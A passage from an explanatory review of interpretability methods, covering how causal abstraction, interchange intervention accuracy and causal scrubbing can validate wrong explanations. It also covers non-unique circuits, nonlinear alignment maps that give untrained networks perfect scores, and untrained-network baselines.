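True counts as 1 and false as 0, and ¬ means "not". The network returns true if h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is greater than 0.5. On ordinary inputs, h₁ and h₂ cancel, so h₃ and h₄ determine the output.

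One high-level model computes "A or B" and "A and B", and returns true if the first is true and the second is false. We align these variables with h₁ and h₂. The other model computes "A without B" and "B without A", and returns true if either is true. We align these with h₃ and h₄.

The second model passes every swap because h₁ and h₂ still cancel. The table gives the network's sum after each swap for the first model.

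| True inputs in base | Copy h₁ from a source with 0, 1 or 2 true inputs | Copy h₂ from a source with 0, 1 or 2 true inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, −1, −2 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | −2, −1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |

With the threshold of 0.5, all of these answers match the first model. For example, copying "A or B" from a source with one true input into a base with none should give true, and the sum is 1, which is above the threshold. Both models therefore have an IIA of 100% for each of their variables.

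Swapping two variables together separates the models. If we copy h₁ and h₂ from the same source, they cancel again and the network keeps the base's answer, but the first model predicts the source's answer. The second model still passes when we copy h₃ and h₄ together. Méloux and colleagues computed IIA for one variable at a time, so joint swaps might have ruled out some of the alignments they counted.

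### Network size and training

They then repeated the search on many networks that differed in size and training conditions. The basic networks had hidden layers of three neurons, and each learned a single logic gate.

| Change | Interpretations of circuits | Alignments of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Two to five neurons per hidden layer | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
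| One to four gates learned at once | Fewer | Fewer |
| Noise added to training inputs | Mean rises from 107,000 to 285,000, although there are fewer circuits | No significant change |
| Less balanced training inputs | More | No significant change |
| Training to a lower error | No significant change below an error of 0.1 | Slightly fewer algorithms at the lowest errors |

No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so training is not the cause.

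The results have conflicting implications for language models, which are far larger than these networks but also have to do many tasks with the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers, which were as small as the Boolean networks, contained 3,209 circuits that gave the right answers. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the complete network, so the complete network has at least that many.

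Later studies found similar non-uniqueness in pretrained language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of repeating a token from earlier in a text. The circuits varied with token frequency and between repeated runs. But connections found with common tokens also helped with rare ones, and the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The researchers suggest that search methods sample from a class of interchangeable circuits. This non-uniqueness is milder than in the XOR example, because the circuits differ but the computation seems to be the same. Different circuits for a task may not always be interchangeable, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports some that were not functionally so.

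Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of 12 selected neurons on two-step questions, such as one that leads from The Lion King to Simba and then to Scar. Across three small language models, copying all 12 neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. But activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so a changed answer is not good evidence that the neurons hold the intermediate name.

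### Inputs that always agree

The choice of inputs can also let a wrong explanation pass. For example, a network might copy its first input to a hidden unit and from there to the output, ignore its second input, and receive only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The high-level model is a chain of three variables, each a copy of the one before. The online puzzle mentioned earlier aligns the first variable with the network's second input, the middle variable with the hidden unit, and the last with the output.

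This model passes the test. On (0, 0), every variable is 0, and setting the hidden unit to 1 changes the output to 1 in both the network and the model. The corresponding results for (1, 1) also match. But the model treats the input that the network ignores as the cause of the output, so on (0, 1) it predicts 1 while the network returns 0.

The model passes only because the puzzle limits interventions to the middle variable. On (0, 0), setting the second input alone to 1 would expose the error, but this is the same as testing the excluded input (0, 1). More generally, for any finite set of inputs, one can construct another network that behaves the same on all of them and differently on the next one. Test results can therefore support a prediction about new inputs only with some assumption about which networks are plausible, just as observational data can't distinguish between some causal graphs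 without further assumptions.

### Resampling activations that should be interchangeable

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis by replacing activations in every way that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D combines the two results with "or". Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C should have no effect.

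On the input (5, 6, 7), we can then replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. We can replace C's activation with one from any input. The method works backwards from the output and makes such replacements at every step, so a single run can mix activations from dozens of inputs. It compares the network's average loss on the task with and without the replacements.

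An interchange intervention usually tests whether the answer changes as predicted, while causal scrubbing tests whether performance stays the same. A hypothesis that makes more specific claims permits more replacements, so the test is harder for it to pass. On a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, the most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the performance, and two less detailed ones recovered 84% and 88%. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every step permits hardly any replacements, so it passes without explaining anything.

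Redwood Research acknowledged that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. In the puzzle, the two inputs are always equal, so a hypothesis about the first permits the same replacements as one about the second.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes failures that happen even when the inputs vary separately. In one, the right answer is the XOR of two bits, but the network always returns the first bit, so it is wrong half of the time. The false hypothesis is that the network returns the second bit. Under this hypothesis the first bit doesn't matter, so it can be replaced at random. After the replacement, the network is still wrong half of the time, so the average loss stays at 0.5 and the hypothesis passes.

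This network does no better than guessing, but a second example shows that a better network can have the same problem. The task is to add several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The network adds them all correctly and then adds 2, so its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number.

| Last number in the input | Last number after replacement | Error |
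|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is still 2, whereas random labels give 6. Half of the answers have changed, but the improvements exactly cancel the losses. This is more likely in networks that make many mistakes, because replacements can improve more of their answers.

Readers of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested comparing the network's outputs before and after the replacements, instead of comparing two average losses. This comparison would reject both false hypotheses, because half the outputs change in each case. One of the method's developers objected that it would also penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise in the outputs. Another suggestion was to judge a hypothesis by the worst set of replacements it permits. The same developer wrote that causal scrubbing is best understood as deriving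 a strong prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a false hypothesis can still make a true prediction.

### Does it matter if several explanations pass?

Several explanations of one system can all be true if they serve different purposes or describe it at different levels of detail. For example, "the network computes XOR" and "the network checks for at least one and not both" are compatible. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by fixing both the purpose and the level of detail. They did not entirely succeed, because some of the formulas differ only by exchanging true and false. But the two decompositions in the four-unit network conflict, because they predict different results for joint swaps.

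A pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues interpret part of the defence of DAS this way. One of the developers of causal scrubbing went further in a later comment on Redwood Research's post, arguing that researchers should judge interpretability techniques by how well they perform on practical tasks instead of by how faithful their explanations are. This makes ties between explanations less important, but researchers still have to say where an explanation applies, because the wrong model in the puzzle predicts perfectly only when the two inputs are the same.

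Researchers who do want a single explanation need criteria beyond simplicity, which did not single one out in the Boolean networks. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest using causal abstraction more fully, which would require researchers to account for all of the network's states and give causal evidence that any omitted part doesn't matter. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies statistical tests to six published circuits, checking how well each preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Such tests can rule out some candidates, but two equally small circuits could pass them all.

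### Comparing sets of implementations

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that one circuit can have several interpretations. They therefore compare interpretations by the set of networks that implement them. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

By this standard, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" are the same interpretation, but the two decompositions in the four-unit network are different interpretations. A network whose only hidden units hold A + B and "A and B" can implement the first decomposition but not the second, because its hidden values are the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The four-unit network implements both if we test one variable at a time, so non-uniqueness here means only that the sets of networks implementing each decomposition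 overlap.

Sun and Toneva measure how far apart two sets are by taking the implementation in either set that is furthest from anything in the other. If I₁ and I₂ are the sets and d is a distance between implementations, this is

$$d_{\mathrm{interp}} = \max\Big(\sup_{F\in I_1}\inf_{G\in I_2} d(F,G),\ \sup_{G\in I_2}\inf_{F\in I_1} d(F,G)\Big).$$

Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, works with samples. It makes a variant of one network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour. It then checks whether the first network's activations are closer to the variant's than to those of a second network, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set of activations into the other more accurately. It also does this with the two networks' roles reversed. If q is the share of comparisons in which the variant is at least as close, the score is

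$$1 - |2q - 1|.$$

If both networks have the same interpretation, the variant should be closer about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0. The researchers don't need to know either interpretation.

The researchers tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sort the list, and two detect duplicates by counting. Using the InterpBench technique, the researchers trained 100 varied transformers for each algorithm. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

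The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of all sizes use one circuit to complete a sentence with the right name, and that GPT-2 small and medium use a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. The variants are also altered copies of the original network, so they may resemble it in ways unrelated to its algorithm.

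Congruity can show that two networks probably share an interpretation, but not which one. The definition also depends on which alignment maps the researcher allows, because more permissive maps enlarge every set of implementations.

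## Perfect scores on networks that cannot do the task

If an alignment map can be any invertible function, almost any network passes the swap test for any high-level model of its task. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves a theorem to this effect. It also reports that some language models with random weights reach an IIA of 100% on a task they cannot do.

### Five assumptions

The theorem concerns a network and a high-level model that solve the same task. It states that some alignment map gives an IIA of 100% for every variable of the high-level model, swapped alone or with others, if five assumptions hold:

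1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. From every layer, the rest of the network can reach every possible output. For each output, at least one activation vector makes the network prefer it to all others.
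4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in an order that follows the high-level model, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The second assumption fails for the earlier adder. Its hidden units hold x and y + z, and no map, however flexible, can recover x + y from them. Large networks seem less likely to lose information. The researchers prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct in every layer. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail if a language model's output layer is so narrow that some tokens can never be ranked first, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

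### A map that does the adding

A small example shows how the map can perform the high-level model's computation. Suppose a network that adds three digits, x, y and z, has two hidden units. The first holds the total x + y + z, which is the output. The second holds the digits run together, such as 123 for (1, 2, 3), and has no effect on the output. The high-level model computes S = x + y and then adds z.

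We can build an alignment map with one coordinate for S and one left over. When a real input produces the activations, the map writes the input's digits as a single number in both coordinates, so (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123). Adding the first two digits of the first coordinate gives S.

If we take (1, 2, 3) as the base and copy the S coordinate from (4, 5, 6), the coordinates become (456, 123). No real input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden values the inverse map returns for it. We add the first two digits of 456 to the last digit of 123, which gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and put 12 in the first hidden unit. The second unit gets a value that nothing else uses, such as −456123, which keeps the map invertible. The network then outputs 12, as the high-level model predicts. If we do this for every pair of inputs, the IIA is 100%, although the network never computes x + y and only outputs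 sums that the map has computed.

The general proof follows the same steps in each layer that contains a variable:

1. Real inputs, together with swaps in earlier layers, can produce only countably many activation vectors. A coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give each of these vectors a different value in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole run that produced it.
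2. A swap combines coordinates from different runs. The combination identifies the base and the sources, so it determines what the high-level model would output.
3. By the third assumption, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that output. Networks are continuous functions, so all vectors close enough to it have the same effect. The inverse map sends the combination to one of these that nothing else uses.
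4. The remaining vectors have no bearing on the test, and the map can pair them up in any way that keeps it invertible.

The researchers describe this construction as a form of extreme overfitting. The construction does not show that training could find such a map from a limited number of examples. A computer could not store the map in this form, because a 32-bit coordinate has only about four billion possible values, far fewer than the number of possible ten-word texts.

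The construction also shows why a network that fails the task can still get a high score. IIA measures only the outputs after swaps. A swap between two different inputs produces a new combination of coordinates, for which the map can produce the right answer even if the network alone would get it wrong. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network's output is unchanged, right or wrong, which is why the theorem needs the fifth assumption.

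### More flexible maps on the equality task

To find out whether training can produce such maps, the researchers returned to the task of judging whether two pairs of objects match. They trained networks with three layers of 16 units, then compared three types of alignment map. The simplest one selected individual neurons. The second was an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The third was a reversible residual network, or RevNet, which splits a vector into two halves, u and v, and repeats the step

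$$u' = u + F(v),\qquad v' = v + G(u').$$

F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(u′) and then F(v) undoes the step exactly, so the map is invertible however complicated F and G are. More steps or wider networks make the map more flexible.

The researchers trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones. With linear maps, IIA for the two relations fell sharply by the third layer, as in the original experiment. With a ten-step RevNet, IIA was close to 100% in all three layers. The evidence that the two relations are separate in the first layer but not in the third therefore depends on restricting the map to linear functions.

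Untrained networks reached an IIA of over 80% with the most flexible maps, compared with about 50% for guessing. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached similar IIA.

The high-level model that stores only the first object was an exception, with IIA near 50% for every type of map. When the researchers trained a RevNet on 1,000 swaps, it fitted more than 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it fitted no more than 55%. The layer therefore seems to contain the information, but in a form too intricate for a map of this size. In the third layer, the closest activations from inputs with the same two relations were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose relations differed. So a RevNet can't align every algorithm with every network, even where a suitable map should exist according to the theorem.

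### Untrained language models

The second task was indirect object identification, in which the network names the recipient. Makelov and colleagues had studied this task in GPT-2 small. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. The researchers tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They swapped half the dimensions in a middle layer.

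The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. With a RevNet as the map, the high-level model aligned well with all four after training and perfectly with all four before it, so the alignment scores did not measure whether a network could do the task. The two smallest models scored lower after training. The researchers suggest that late in training these models' activations come to point in similar directions, which makes inputs harder for the map to distinguish.

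The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-step RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first, and a four-step RevNet did nearly as well, apart from a dip at training step 1,000. Maps with one or two steps reached 100% only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. Training therefore made it possible to find the variable with a simpler map. The eight-step RevNet's IIA could not show this change because it was already near 100% at the first checkpoint.

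The maps probably learned part of the task themselves. When the researchers trained a map for the untrained 31-million model, the map's loss stayed level for about 2,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, as can happen when a network discovers a rule. However, one of five versions of the 410-million model trained from different random starting weights learned the task but did not align even with a RevNet. The researchers suspect they had not trained that map well enough.

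### What linear maps can and cannot tell apart

The clearest evidence for restricting the map comes from networks with a known algorithm. The task has six objects, and the answer is

$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r),$$

where p, q and r say whether the first, second and third pairs match. One algorithm computes the two bracketed parts and joins them with "or". The other computes q and "p or r" and joins them with "and". They always give the same answer. The researchers used interchange intervention training to build one network that stores the first algorithm's variables in its second layer and another that stores the second algorithm's variables there. They then froze each network and tested both algorithms on it.

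| Algorithm built into the network | Alignment map | IIA for the first algorithm | IIA for the second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| First | RevNet | nearly equal to the second | nearly equal to the first |
| Second | Linear | about 65% | about 100% |
| Second | RevNet | 100% | 100% |

An inert location would score about 50%, because half of the swaps should change the answer. IIA identified the right algorithm in both networks when the maps were linear, but the difference almost disappeared with RevNets.

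*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that helps explain these perfect scores. The circuit does the equality task with two intermediate variables, D and E. D is 1 if the left pair matches, but it has no effect on the output. E is the final answer, which the output copies. The high-level model we want to find has a variable for each pair and compares them at the end. A nonlinear map can construct these variables by using D for the left pair and "D equals E" for the right pair.

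Suppose both pairs match in the base, so D and E are both 1, and we copy the left variable from a source whose left pair differs. The new coordinates are 0 for the left pair and 1 for the right. The inverse map converts them back by setting D to 0 and, because the right coordinate requires E to equal D, setting E to 0 too. The answer changes to false, as the high-level model predicts, but the final comparison was computed by the inverse map instead of the circuit.

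A linear map can't do this. The change a linear swap makes to the activations depends only on the difference between source and base. If the circuit's state is written as (D, E), that difference is (−1, 0) both for a swap from (0, 1) into (1, 1) and for a swap from (0, 0) into (1, 0), so both swaps must change E by the same amount. But the high-level model requires E to fall from 1 to 0 in the first swap and rise from 0 to 1 in the second.

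Restricting the map may hide variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained by Csordás and colleagues to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But most searches have assumed linearity, so this is only weak evidence that none exist.

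The researchers think linear maps may also learn part of the task, because the maps' IIA on the name task was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy.

A compromise would be to allow some nonlinearity and penalise complexity, but nobody has a principled way to weigh complexity against IIA. Researchers had the same dispute about probes, and their proposals included measuring how well a probe fits arbitrary labels and how much information is needed to describe it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that those debates never settled the question. The paper reports that linear maps follow the network's accuracy during training and calls this suggestive, but says it cannot be turned into a formal argument for linearity.

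### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical system a computer. An early answer was that its physical states must map onto the states of a computation so that the two sequences match. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes computation trivial. For example, a machine might alternate between states A and B. A rock is never in the same physical state twice, so over four seconds it passes through four different ones. If we call the first and third "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock has run the machine's program by this definition.

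David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if it would also have made the right transitions from states it did not enter. The rock's labels cover only the states it did enter. He also described each state of the computation as a combination of components instead of a single unit. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the components do.

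Causal abstraction seems to meet both demands, since it gives each variable its own coordinates and uses swaps to test what would happen in states that did not occur. But the theorem shows that these demands exclude very little if any invertible function can define the parts. The alignment map then contains the computation, as the labels do in the rock example. The theorem is narrower than Putnam's argument in one respect, because it requires a network that already gives the right answers. It implies that such a network implements every algorithm for its task, whereas Putnam's argument would imply that a rock implements every program.

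### Control and prediction

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and respond in part that it may be good news. On a widely held view, explaining a system causally means identifying what one could change to control it. The proof gives a method for controlling a network in terms of the high-level model's variables, including changing one variable without disturbing the others. They are therefore inclined to accept that causal abstraction under any invertible map is both necessary and sufficient for implementation.

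The problem with this answer is that the map may provide all the control. In the untrained Pythia models, a swap produces the right name because the map computes which name is needed and outputs activations that produce it. An experimenter could reliably control any network in the same way, by calculating the desired output and overwriting the last layer, but this would not explain how the network behaves without intervention.

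They add that finding the right interventions may be too hard in practice, and that the experiments could not extract them from multi-layered networks. This doesn't match most of the results, since RevNets reached near-perfect scores in every layer of the equality networks and in the Pythia models, but it does fit the failure to align the first object.

An alignment is useful if it helps predict what a network will do with new inputs. For comparison, suppose a child correctly judges whether two shapes and two faces form matching pairs. If we explain this by saying that the child compares the two relations, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows in place of faces. If the child fails, the variable we proposed does not stand for sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues expect variables that are native to the way a network works to help with such predictions, and this is their stronger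 argument for preferring linear maps. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

This is a reasonable standard for choosing between alignments, but the theorem still holds. It covers every input on the list, including held-out ones, so every algorithm has a map that passes on all of them. Testing on new inputs can reject only a particular map learned from a sample. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that prediction needs stricter limits on the map than their definition contains, and they expect the right limits to differ between brains and artificial networks.

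### Names that the map has not met

In the main experiment on the name task, the training and test swaps shared names but no sentences. The researchers repeated it on the 410-million-parameter model with different names in the two sets. Even the flexible maps now failed on the untrained network. On the trained network, a RevNet still aligned perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well. The maps for the untrained network had probably succeeded earlier by learning, name by name, which activations make it produce each answer.

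This is the best evidence for testing on new kinds of input, since it separated the two networks even with a nonlinear map. However, new inputs are not always enough. In the equality task, the objects are random vectors, so practically every object in the test swaps was new, yet untrained networks still scored over 80%. The map could learn a general way to compare vectors, which worked as well on new objects as on old ones. A test on new inputs therefore rules out a map that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned the algorithm. The test is stronger if the new inputs differ in a way the map could not have learned to handle.

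### Untrained networks as a baseline

The experiments on untrained networks suggest a simple control, which the study of Alpaca already used in a limited form. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for interpretability methods in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number.

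In a similar example for language models, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. They propose applying each method to the same architecture with random weights and treating that result as the null hypothesis.

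A simple version of such a test runs the whole search on the trained network and on R untrained ones. If k of the untrained networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

$$\frac{k+1}{R+1}.$$

If none of 99 untrained networks reaches the trained network's score, p is 0.01. If they all reach 100%, as happened with flexible maps on the name task with familiar names, p is 1 and the trained network's perfect score is not evidence that it implements the model. Each untrained network must go through the same choice of layers and tokens, and the same repeated searches, as the trained one. Otherwise the test compares the best of many attempts with a single attempt, which is the mistake in the salmon study. The test therefore takes a lot of computation when each search is as slow as the one in Alpaca.

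Méloux and colleagues applied a formal test of this type to probes. It removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller, but they call it a very low bar. A trained network can beat untrained ones for many reasons, since training reorganises activations in ways that make many related variables easier to reach. With linear maps, the wrong algorithm scored 65% and 75% in the networks built to use its rival, well above the 50% of an inert location. If untrained networks also scored near 50%, the wrong algorithm would pass a significance test even though the trained networks do not use it.

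With a flexible map, an untrained baseline network can also score higher than a trained network that does use the variable. The untrained network preserves almost everything about its input, whereas the trained one may discard or compress what it does not need, as the small Pythia models seem to have done. A p-value of 1 therefore means the score is uninformative and does not show that the algorithm is absent.

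Méloux and colleagues trace such problems to a lack of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if different values would lead to different observations, so that enough data could reveal the true value. With unrestricted maps, every algorithm for a task predicts the observed results of every swap, so more swaps cannot help to choose between the algorithms. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation against meaningful alternatives as well as random networks. For alignment scores, this means comparing rival algorithms with the map restricted enough for their scores to differ. Requiring the map to be linear was enough in the networks built to use a known algorithm.
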